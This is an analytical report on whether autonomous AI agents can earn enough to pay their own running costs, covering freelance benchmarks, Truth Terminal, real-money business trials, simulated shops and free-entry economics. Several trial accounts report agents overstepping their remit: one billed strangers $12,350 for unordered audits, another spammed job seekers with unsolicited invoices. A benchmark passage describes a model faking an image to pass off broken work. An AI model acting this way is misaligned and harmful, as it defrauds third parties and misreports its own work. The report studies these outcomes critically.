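| Source | Who pays | Access the agent needs | Does the income recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 sales | Developers, companies, other agents | A wallet and a public server | Yes, while buyers keep coming |
| Freelance work | Clients | A verified account and a way to withdraw money | Only if it keeps winning jobs |
| Content | Advertisers or subscribers | A platform account that can receive payouts | Yes, while the audience stays |
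| Trading | Traders on the losing side | A wallet and capital | Unpredictably, and it can be negative |
| Issuing a crypto token | Speculators | A wallet and a launch site | Mostly a single windfall |
| Gifts | Admirers and promoters | A public address | Rarely |

### Freelance work

Freelance jobs pay far more than x402 calls. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do such jobs, using 240 projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis that professionals had completed for pay. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork and had a median price of $200 and a mean of $632.60. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

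When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed 15.8%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the improvement came from a second agent that criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision.

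At these rates, the work could come close to paying for itself. If the agents attempted projects at random and collected the full human price for each success, Fable 5 would earn an average of $100 per attempt (15.8% × $632.60) and Opus 4.8 would earn $53. The evaluators capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, a limit they chose so that most attempts would stay below it, and Opus 4.8's at $50. An agent that accepted only the kinds of work it did well would earn more per attempt.

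But this assumes that the agent wins every job it wants and that failures cost it nothing beyond the computing. The index also leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients. An agent may not detect its own failures, either. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety could compare each result with the professional's version, yet it still passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed.

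The market for simple jobs is also shrinking, because clients can use AI themselves. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's management said AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, and that entry-level projects fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in a year, but the average payment per contract fell 13%.

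SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts. After ChatGPT appeared, credentials, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired in the fields most exposed to language models, and the hourly rate became a better predictor. This change could help an agent with no history and low costs to compete on price, if the platform allowed it to sell there.

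### Content and trading

An agent can write articles, make videos or run a social-media account cheaply, but it has difficulty collecting the money. Large platforms share advertising revenue with account holders who supply tax and bank details, which an ownerless agent doesn't have. It could charge readers through x402 instead, but it would have to find them without the platform's audience.

Trading is easy for an agent to start but hard to profit from. Decentralised exchanges run on smart contracts and accept any wallet. The active wallets in Jin and colleagues' sample of registered agents made 13,079 exchange trades in seven months, 15% of all their transactions, but these figures don't measure profit. After fees, a trader without an advantage loses money on average. A small balance also makes it harder to cover running costs. The hourly agent costs $701 a year, so with $1,000 of capital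 it would need an annual return of 70% to cover its costs.

### Issuing a crypto token

Anyone with a wallet can create a crypto token in a few minutes, keep part of the supply and sell the rest. The buyers usually get no claim on earnings and are betting that someone else will pay more for the token. Qu and colleagues identified token sales as the typical income of existing self-funding systems. Some launch sites also pay the creator a share of trading fees, but only while people keep trading the token.

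The value of the creator's remaining holdings can be very misleading. Many of these tokens trade against a pool that holds both the token and a currency, and the pool sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If the pool holds *R* dollars and *T* tokens, someone who sells *q* tokens receives

*R* × *q* ÷ (*T* + *q*)

before fees. Suppose the pool holds $100,000 and 10 million tokens, so that each token is priced at one cent. An agent with 100 million tokens appears to own $1 million. If it sold them all, it would receive $90,909, and the price would fall by more than 99%. No sale can bring in more than the pool contains.

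### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known case of an AI "earning" a fortune, did so through a combination of content, a crypto token and gifts. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, launched the chatbot in 2024. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he built it on Meta's open-weight Llama model, trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and gave it limited autonomy to post on X. It joked, wrote manifestos and promoted a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme.

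Arkham (2024) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024. At constant prices, that would pay for the hourly agent for 71 years. On October 10 somebody else launched a crypto token, GOAT, named after the mock religion. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, and its total value soon reached $450 million. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, the AI wrote the posts, but Ayrey approved them before publication.

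Promoters of other joke tokens then sent theirs to the bot's wallet, hoping for publicity. CryptoRank described a portfolio of more than 500 such tokens, worth $43 million on paper, and warned that selling them would practically kill the projects behind them. *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human* put the peak value of the wallets linked to the bot and to Ayrey at $66 million, but neither figure measures how much cash the bot could have raised.

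Truth Terminal has never been ownerless. Ayrey initially said he managed its wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He later announced that a foundation established in early 2025 would hold the wallets and intellectual property. In the statement Coinlive translated, he called this short-term "guardianship" or "custody" and said he eventually aimed to make the bot a sovereign entity. CoinGape reported that he had also assembled a council of people to be its agents and advocates.

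The handover may not be complete. In October 2025, Walker, in *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*, still described Ayrey as building the foundation. The foundation legally holds whatever assets Ayrey has transferred to it, Ayrey holds the rest, and the bot holds none.

Truth Terminal's case is also weak evidence that other agents could do the same. It was a novelty with a human publicist and a famous patron, and Blockworks notes that Solana has millions of joke tokens. It also did not sell a service that customers would need again the next month.

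### What stops an agent from collecting money

Most of the better-paying sources of income require proof of identity. Banks, card processors and many crypto exchanges must check who their customers are, and freelance platforms verify their workers. A person could lend the agent an account, but would then control the money in it. If the agent used a false identity, the platform could close the account and keep the balance, and the agent would have nobody to appeal on its behalf.

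These checks stem from the agent's lack of *legal personality*, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Legal systems generally grant it to human beings and to bodies such as companies, but not to programs. An ownerless agent therefore can't make an enforceable contract, own a copyright or sue a client who refuses to pay. A client who receives bad work has nobody to sue either, so clients have good reason to offer the agent only small jobs.

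Payment in advance protects the agent from clients who don't pay, and at a few cents a call the buyer risks little. But this protection depends on the payment software working. The bug reports that Jin and colleagues examined include cases where a program delivered its work although the payment had failed, and one where a server rejected a valid payment. On a job worth several hundred dollars, a buyer would want the money held until the work was approved, which requires someone to judge the work. An agent that turns to fraud, theft or extortion avoids most of these barriers, but it risks having its funds seized and losing its hosting.

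## What happened when agents were told to earn money

In 2026, several companies and hobbyists gave AI agents real money and told them to make more. Almost every agent cost more to run than it earned. The main exception was the office vending machine, which already had customers in the building.

### Seven agents with $300 each

The trial with the fullest accounts is Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each agent used a different frontier model and had $300 in a bank account, an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, a Stripe payment account, and 72 hours to follow the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

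The agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid audits of public code. It emailed the code's owners until it hit its provider's limit, then subscribed to a second email service, which blocked it after 113 messages. It then turned to Stripe, which emails invoices to customers, and billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. The agent running Grok 4.5 advertised résumé rewrites to people it found in a job seekers' thread on the forum Hacker News. One of them complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. The agent also sent $81 of unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents early and cancelled the invoices.

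The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from outsiders. (One paid itself $5.) They spent about $360 of their $2,100, and Bottleneck Labs separately paid about $2,800 for inference, which works out at

$2,800 ÷ (7 agents × 3 days) = $133 per agent per day

This is more than twice the full daily cost budgeted earlier for the all-day agent on Claude Opus 5.5. It understates what an active agent cost, because almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, one of them for over 40 hours straight.

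In an earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent got $350, 24 hours and a live iPhone app that already had 61 users. Bot detection kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple and Meta. It spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid 50 testers to try the app and encouraged them to buy it. It also changed the app's price six times, finally making it free. The app gained five users and no revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, so inference presumably accounted for the roughly $347 not spent on the campaign.

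### Fifteen businesses that bought advertising

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, launched a larger trial on November 30, 2026. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules required delivery within 24 hours and banned cold outreach and anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

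| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before inference costs. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by profit because it spent the least. It put only $65 per business into advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Ranking by profit over just three days favors agents that do little. An agent that had to pay its own bills would run out of money more slowly this way, but it would still run out.

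Fable's results are more informative. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent $1,711 to find customers, or about $156 per sale. The average sale brought in only $63, though that would pay for the hourly agent for a month. All the sales came through Google Ads, and Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 and nearly covered the spending, not counting inference and the cost of serving the extra customers.

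The best of the 15, Rescheck Desk, came closer to breaking even than that average suggests. It prepared energy-code reports for building permits, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists it with four sales and a loss of $134. Faisal puts its revenue at $316, so it recovered about 70% of what it spent. Four sales in three days is a tiny sample, but it is the strongest result here for an agent that had to find strangers willing to pay.

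### Agents that publish their own accounts

Several agents have blogs on which they report their own finances. Nobody outside the experiments has audited these figures.

In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the agent samiopenlife reported a budget of $30 a day. The $2,370 appears to be that budget multiplied by the number of days rather than a sum of actual bills. One client paid the $50 for a bot in the second week, which covered 40 hours of running. Two publishing platforms suspended the agent's accounts without explanation, an agent marketplace rejected all its bids, and a listing on another brought no work. The agent said all its sales channels had failed within 40 days. It kept running for another 39 days, at a cost of about $1,170, while it wrote essays and built a website for other agents. Even at the hourly agent's $1.92 a day, the 79 days would have cost $152, three times what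 samiopenlife earned.

Running Unattended is a business operated by an agent called Tally. Its owner set up the accounts and gave it a $100 prepaid card and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. In *Week 2*, which has the latest available figures, Tally (2026) reported no revenue and no spending as of October 12, day 15. The owner must have been paying for the model separately, since Tally had already completed 52 work sessions. The site had drawn 131 visitors in two weeks, and two people had opened a checkout page but left without paying.

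Tally started by selling a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. Tally recorded in *A business with nobody at the desk* that on day 2 it found another AI selling similar kits that still showed no revenue after about 200 days. It later switched to visual effects for video games, a product with proven demand. A comparable pack had raised about $11,700 from 642 buyers. But the marketplace where those buyers shop blocked Tally's browser at sign-up, and the owner had not replied to its messages since day 2. Tally estimated it would probably earn $0 to $500 over the remaining 45 days.

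Some agents ask for money. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the magazine Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. Many offered to write articles for pay. One, called Yun, was trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and said its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. It described looking for work as "a survival mechanic", because every action drained its budget. These figures come from Yun itself, and its story of hardship may be partly a sales technique.

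A few agents have had small successes, all reported by their makers. In *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, agenthustler (2026) reported a first $6.74 after 41 days and more than 200 runs. Operation Talon, a newsletter about an agent with $200 and 90 days to build a business, reported a first sale within nine days. The buyer found the $29 playbook, one of over 20 products, without any promotion. That sale would have covered the hourly agent's costs for nine days (about $17), but Talon's own costs were probably higher because it ran on a Mac mini and had created five further agents.

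Other accounts end before the agent has earned anything. In *What nobody tells you about running as an AI agent*, the agent Zac had written 127 blog posts and listed four products in about two days, but had earned nothing. *I Am an AI Agent Running a Real Business With Real Money*, by Wren Collective, described a contest in which five agents each got £20 and 12 months to make the most profit. In an early report, Wren Collective had no revenue yet and was waiting for its operator to unblock its revenue tools.

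### Agents that stop when they cannot pay

On a few platforms, an agent that runs out of money stops. The best documented is build or die, where each agent has a crypto wallet, pays for its computing from a deposit and can sell services through x402. When its balance reaches zero, the agent can no longer wake, and the platform takes away its machine after 24 hours unless the owner has added money.

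build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight agents that had spent the most. After 37 days they had spent $51.73 between them, or about 17 cents per agent per day, far below the budgets worked out earlier. They checked websites, reported crypto prices or did similar small jobs, mostly for a few cents a call at most. Three of them also appear in a list of paid services with their number of calls, and for each the deposit equals $15 plus the price of those calls, to within a cent. If this pattern holds for all eight, they had earned $1.02 in total, or 2% of their costs.

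The company says that many agents earn money and that those that cover their costs "live indefinitely". Its figures are not evidence for the second claim, because $15 lasts 73 to 95 days at these rates of spending, and all eight agents would have been alive on day 37 without a single customer. Their equal ages and nearly equal deposits also suggest that one sponsor, possibly the platform itself, started all of them. Agents that use a more expensive model run out of money much sooner. build or die's *paid-apijj* describes an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 that had less than a day of funds left after six wake-ups.

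The company publishes balances for individual agents but gives no survival rate, such as the share still running after 90 days. For Automaton, the template whose copies also stop when they cannot pay, it is unclear how long copies typically last or whether any has covered its costs. According to *Day 2/90*, the operator of AgentForge, a hobbyist version, would shut down its server unless it earned $300 a month within 90 days. *Day 2/90* was written on the second day, when AgentForge had earned nothing, so it does not show whether the agent survived.

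The table covers the online trials with at least some reported revenue or cost. "Plus inference" means the reported cost excludes the cost of running the model.

| Trial | Money provided | Time covered | Revenue | Reported cost | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $300 each | 72 hours | $0 | about $3,160 | Experimenter |
| Bottleneck Labs, iPhone app | $350 | 24 hours | $0 | $447 | Experimenter |
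| Andon Labs, 15 businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | $826 | about $3,568, plus inference | Experimenter, via Faisal |
| samiopenlife | $30 a day | 79 days | $50 | about $2,370 | Agent |
| Running Unattended | $100 | 14 of 60 days | $0 | $0, plus inference | Agent |
| agenthustler | Not stated | 41 days | $6.74 | Not stated | Maker |
| Operation Talon | $200 | 9 of 90 days | At least $29 | Not stated | Maker |
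| build or die, eight agents | about $15 each | 37 days | about $1 (inferred) | $51.73 | Platform |

### Simulated shops and real ones

Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to build up its bank balance by running a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some go out of business. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515 over five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619, but it earned nothing in either of the Bottleneck Labs trials.

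Unlike the online trials, the simulation supplies the customers. Its software generates sales based on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, so an agent that stocks suitable products at sensible prices will sell them without having to get anyone's attention, earn a stranger's trust or pass a bot check. The benchmark measures buying, pricing and the ability to keep track of a business for a year. These skills are useful, but the agents in the online trials mostly failed before they could use them.

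The score also excludes the cost of running the model. Andon Labs says that a run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens. At the price of Opus 5.5, these would cost $1,200 to $2,000, and input tokens would add to that. The top models might still be profitable after these costs, but weaker ones might not.

Even guaranteed work doesn't always keep agents going. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six agents in each of 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days. The agents started with 38 units of "energy", and in most of the worlds they stopped when it ran out. Each used 3 units a day plus 0.08 per model call, and could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three puzzles a day together offered 70 units, more than twice the roughly 29 a day that six active agents used in the 12 main worlds. But they solved only 62 puzzles, which earned back about a quarter of the energy they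 used. They lasted 11 days on average, compared with about eight if they had earned nothing.

The agents also gave each other energy. Zhang and Shang counted 34 gifts to agents that would otherwise have had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. Gifts can keep a particular agent alive, but they don't increase the group's total income.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs staff restocked it and acted as its wholesaler. The shop lost money, partly because Anthropic employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

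Newer models did better. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account, reports that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better. Neither account gives figures or says whether the profit is after the cost of inference, and Andon Labs may have an interest in reporting success because it now offers its business-running software, Pion, to others. The result is still plausible, because an office machine has regular customers a few steps away and little competition. But those customers can also talk the agent into losing money. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that another machine Andon Labs helped set up went bankrupt after Wall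 Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away its stock.

Shops that have to attract the public have done worse. Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco in April 2026 with $100,000 and an agent called Luna in charge. Slashdot, quoting the news site SFGate, reported in September that $60,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of the model. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, despite the store's good location.

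In Stockholm, an agent called Mona runs a café for the same company. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and used up over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that were in none of the café's dishes. An Andon Labs employee suggested that it forgot earlier orders once they had dropped out of the text the model could read. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. The technews summary attributes the losses of both shops largely to rent and wages. But Tuutti found that on many days the model alone cost at least as much as the café took in, so on those days the café would have made no profit even without rent or wages.

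### Why the agents failed

*Too few customers* is the most common cause, and it makes the other causes hard to judge. The seven Bottleneck Labs agents attracted 11 genuine visitors between them. If those visitors had bought at the same rate as people who clicked on Fable's ads, the chance of even one sale would have been about one in six, so we can infer little from the lack of revenue about what the agents were selling. At that rate, Running Unattended's 131 visitors would have produced about two sales, so its result is slightly stronger evidence of a weak offer, though many of those visitors may have come to read about the experiment.

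*Blocked accounts* resulted partly from a lack of customers. Agents that could not attract buyers sent mass emails, and the email services cut them off. Other agents were blocked before they had done anything wrong. Tally could not sign up to the marketplace it had chosen, and the iPhone app's agent could not post where its potential users were. Better models may remove some technical obstacles, but platforms that ban automated accounts will probably also get better at detecting them.

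*Idle spending* is different from idleness. An agent that sleeps when it has nothing useful to do sensibly saves money on inference, but one that sleeps through most of a three-day trial wastes time it could have used to find customers. Tally's sessions had a median length of about four minutes, compared with a norm of 60, usually because it was waiting for its owner. samiopenlife, by contrast, stayed active and spent $30 a day working on projects that brought in nothing.

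*Poor choice of product* is harder to establish, but there is a pattern. Many agents sold articles, résumé rewrites, code reviews and other things that buyers could get from their own AI model. Others sold accounts of being an agent, including Tally's playbook, Wren Collective's £5.99 field manual and a $5 set of essays by samiopenlife. Fable's two best-selling products by revenue were permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, which people need for a specific purpose by a specific date. Both fit the rule against selling anything a chatbot could supply, but Fable's other businesses followed the same rule and sold little.

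Of these four causes, the lack of customers probably matters most. Every sale in the 15-business trial came through paid search, which shows an offer to people already looking for it. The agents that relied on emails, posts and blogs got very little in return. But advertising requires money up front and an account that the ad company accepts.

### How sponsors affect the results

All of these agents had human sponsors, which biases the results in both directions, though on revenue it mostly favours the agents. Sponsors supplied bank accounts, Stripe accounts and premises that an ownerless agent couldn't get in its own name. In several trials they also paid for inference outside the agents' budgets. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff at the San Francisco store. Without this help, most of the agents could not have accepted a card payment, so an ownerless agent would probably have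 earned less.

Sponsors also restricted how the agents could make money. Bottleneck Labs stopped two agents after they started sending fake invoices, and Andon Labs and Tally's owner banned spam. An ownerless agent might profit from fake invoices or spam, at least until Stripe or its bank closed the account. Three days is also too short to build a reputation or gain repeat customers.

The trials mostly overstate the costs a self-funding agent would face. Sponsors paid for frontier models, so the agents had little reason to economise, and $133 a day is about 23 times the full cost of running the all-day agent on a cheap model. A frugal agent could survive on much less revenue, but most of the online trials earned too little to cover even those lower costs, and Fable's businesses lost money even before inference costs. Operation Talon may be an exception, if its first sale was not a fluke.

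Published trials may also underrepresent profitable agents, because failed experiments make good stories and people whose agents earn a steady income have reason to hide methods that others could copy. However, the x402 payment records don't depend on people choosing to publish, and the typical catalogued seller in those records has earned only a few dollars.

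## Competition and the number of agents a market can hold

Most agents in the trials never found enough customers. An agent that does find them is likely to face competition, because software is easy to copy. Anyone who notices that it earns $20 a day and costs $5 to run can launch a similar one, and an agent like Automaton can launch copies of itself. The copies share the same customers or undercut each other's prices, so each earns less. People and agents keep launching copies as long as they expect a new one to earn back its costs. Economists call this *free entry*. It pushes the profit of a typical newcomer towards zero, even if the original idea was good.

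### Which agents leave

Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, gave the standard model of this process. A firm pays a one-off entry cost that it cannot recover, and then learns how productive it is. From then on it pays a fixed cost every period, while its productivity changes at random, with good periods tending to follow good ones. Before each period it can leave, which is worth zero to it. Two conditions settle who is in the market:

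- expected future value of a firm at the cut-off = 0
- expected value of a new firm = entry cost

A firm leaves as soon as its productivity falls below the cut-off. A firm just above the cut-off is probably already losing money, but it stays because it may recover, and if it left, it would have to pay the entry cost again to return.

Agents can break this rule by stopping too early or too late. An agent without money or credit stops on the first day it can't pay, even if its prospects are good. If it still has money, it may continue long after it should have quit, as samiopenlife did for 39 days after its sales channels had failed.

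Hopenhayn finds that higher entry costs protect existing firms, which then last longer. Reputation could protect established agents in the same way, since a copy of an agent's code doesn't come with its reviews. He also finds that the newest firms are the most likely to fail, under fairly general conditions, and that if input prices stay the same, higher demand increases the number of firms without changing how long they last. A boom in demand for agents' services could therefore support many more agents without making them last longer.

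### Carrying capacity

The *carrying capacity* of a market is the largest number of agents that its revenue can support. Suppose buyers spend *R* dollars a day, and *N* similar agents share it equally. Each agent costs *c* a day to run and *F* to start, and lasts *L* days on average. In a steady market, *N*/*L* agents die each day and the same number replace them. Free entry makes total revenue equal total cost:

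*R* = *N* × *c* + (*N*/*L*) × *F*

so

*N* = *R* / (*c* + *F*/*L*)

Take an invented market with revenue of $10,000 a day, where an agent costs $5 a day to run and $100 to start, and lasts 50 days. Then

*N* = 10,000 / (5 + 100/50) = 10,000 / 7 ≈ 1,430

Each agent earns $7 a day, of which $5 keeps it running and $2 goes toward repaying its start-up cost. About 29 agents shut down and 29 start every day.

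| Agents in the market | Daily revenue of each | Left after running costs | Days to recover $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | $5 | 20 |
| 1,430 | $7 | $2 | 50 |
| 2,000 | $5 | $0 | Never |
| 3,000 | $3.33 | –$1.67 | Never |

With 1,000 agents in the market, a new one recovers its start-up cost in less than half its expected life, so more enter. Existing agents can keep running when there are 2,000, but starting another would lose money, so the number falls as agents die. The market can hold more agents if they last longer, because less of the revenue is spent on replacing them. It could hold 667 if agents lasted 10 days and 1,923 if they lasted 500.

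Hopenhayn also shows that average profit before entry costs must be at least the entry cost times the rate of turnover. Here that minimum is *F*/*L*, which is the same $2. If whoever pays for new agents values early income more than late income, they need a bit more than $2, and the market holds slightly fewer agents.

The formula also assumes that whoever starts an agent wants the money back. Sponsors who launch agents out of curiosity don't, and enough of them can push the number of agents above the carrying capacity for as long as they keep paying. This may partly explain why the average x402 seller takes in only $7.58 a month, although many of those sellers are companies with other income.

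### Why cheaper compute need not make an agent safer

When running costs, *c*, fall for everyone, competition lowers prices. The effect on sales, revenue and the number of agents depends on the *elasticity* of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If prices change in proportion to costs, the quantity sold varies as *c* to the power −*e*. Revenue, *R*, is price times quantity, so it varies as *c* to the power 1 − *e*. Ignoring start-up costs, the number of agents is *R*/*c*, which varies as *c* to the power −*e*.

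The table halves the running cost in the invented market, with *F* set to zero.

| | Daily revenue of the market | Agents | Daily revenue of each | Daily cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10,000 | 2,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| After, *e* = 0.5 | $7,071 | 2,828 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| After, *e* = 2 | $20,000 | 8,000 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The number of agents rises by 41% in the first case and quadruples in the second, but in both cases each agent's revenue falls by as much as its costs. If starting an agent still costs $100, its full daily cost falls only from $7 to $4.50, and the number of agents rises by 25% in the first case and 142% in the second.

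An individual agent keeps the saving until prices adjust, and any money it already holds lasts longer. It is unclear whether the agent also lives longer once the market has settled. Hopenhayn proved that a lower fixed cost lets weaker firms survive if market prices affect all firms' profits in the same proportion. But he also constructed an example in which cutting the fixed cost by 90% raised the cut-off for survival by 65%, because the price of the product fell by more than half.

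There are no good measurements of the elasticity of demand for what agents sell. The nearest evidence is on demand for inference. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that sold the same open-weight models through OpenRouter at different prices, and estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11. These figures overstate how much total demand responds to price, because a company that cuts its price also takes customers from its rivals, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, describes overall demand as inelastic, although people used some very cheap models for far more tasks.

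Demand may respond more to price over longer periods. During 2026, the average price on OpenRouter fell 83% while paid use grew 44-fold. This would imply an elasticity of about 2.1 if price were the only cause, but models also improved and more businesses adopted them. Still, any elasticity above zero means that cheaper compute increases the number of agents.

### How fast automated profits disappear

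Trading bots provide the best evidence on this, because public records show roughly what each trade earned. Many of these bots do *arbitrage*, which means buying something and selling it, or its equivalent, at a higher price.

On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, a bet on the winning candidate in an election pays $1. A set of bets against several candidates is worth a fixed amount of cash plus bets on the remaining candidates, and a smart contract lets traders convert one into the other. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found that the median profit per conversion fell from about $1 up to July 2024 to 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and to 8 cents by early 2026, halving roughly every six months. Economy AI models take about 13 months to halve in price, so the revenue of an agent that relied on these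 trades would fall faster than its inference costs. Gebele and colleagues caution that the mix of markets and the amount of money in them also changed.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) put arbitrage profits on Polymarket at $40 million, whereas Gebele and colleagues counted $291,424 over the same 12 months. The larger figure includes trades that did not cover unlikely outcomes and so carried some risk. The smaller figure is a better guide to what a bot could reliably earn. The fall in profit per conversion doesn't depend on either estimate.

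Speed is another obstacle. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) found only seven exploitable single-market mispricings across 3,042 basketball markets, lasting a median of 3.6 seconds. An agent that calls its model once a minute would miss nearly all of them. It would have to write a conventional bot and compete with other traders' bots.

Competitors can arrive within days. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) studied arbitrage bots on the Base blockchain from June 2025 to February 2026. One type searches for profitable trades by submitting many attempts, most of which fail. When two new crypto tokens launched in early September, the number of these bots active each week rose from 30–50 to 220, then fell to 62 two weeks later. Of the 504 active during those four weeks, 464 appeared at no other time in the study. Competition also wasted a lot of effort, with 46 failed attempts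 for every success across all types of bot.

However, competition does not always reduce the profit on each trade. According to a Richmond Fed article, Budish, Cramton and Shim studied two American investments that track the same stock index. The median gap between their prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the gaps were as profitable as before. Competition had instead raised the cost of being first. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, since every firm has to pay for speed and none ends up better off.

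The gains can also go to whoever controls access. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimated that 19 traders took in $233.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025 by exploiting price gaps between conventional exchanges and decentralised ones on Ethereum. The top three took 73% of this and paid about 71% of their revenue to block builders, the businesses that decide which transactions go into the next block. Similarly, as more agents bid for the same search ads to find customers, more of their margin goes to the company selling the ads.

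Seven of the 19 had stopped trading by October 2024, and by early 2025 those three traders were taking about 90% of the revenue. Stock markets show similar concentration. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found that six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses in races to trade first. The carrying-capacity formula assumes equal shares, so it can greatly overstate the number of survivors. If three agents took 90% of the revenue in the invented market, the remaining $1,000 a day would support only about 143 others.

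Services probably lose their margins more slowly than trades do, because a customer may stay with a familiar seller, whereas a trade goes to whoever gets there first. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies selling inference rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, yet prices for the same open-weight model still varied widely between them. The average payment for AI-related creative work on Upwork fell by 13% in a year, compared with about 75% a year for Polymarket conversions.

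### Ownerless agents against operated ones

An owner can lend an agent money in a bad month, repair it when a website changes, sign contracts for it and bring it customers. But owners want a profit, or at least payment for their time. An ownerless agent can keep running at zero profit, so it might survive in a niche that earns too little to interest an owner.

The value of repairs is hard to see in the data. In July 2025, Base began ordering transactions in 200-millisecond slices instead of two-second blocks, which put bots that search by trial and error at a disadvantage. Wu and Öz counted 983 active bots in the four weeks before the change and 462 in the four weeks after, though some bots were already leaving because an earlier boom in crypto tokens had ended. Only 174 bots were active in both periods, and 167 of those kept the same basic design, so apparently few owners adapted the bots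 they had. But some of the 288 new bots in the later period were probably replacements from the same owners, since a redesigned bot often gets a new address. An ownerless agent would have to notice the problem and redesign itself before its money ran out.

Business relationships seem to bring volume rather than high margins. In the Ethereum study, the three leaders all had close ties to a particular block builder, and they kept 18% to 28% of their revenue on a typical trade. Traders without such ties typically kept 30% to 70%. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) also found that bots kept a larger share where competition appeared weaker. This supports half of the niche argument, because margins can be higher in small markets than in large ones.

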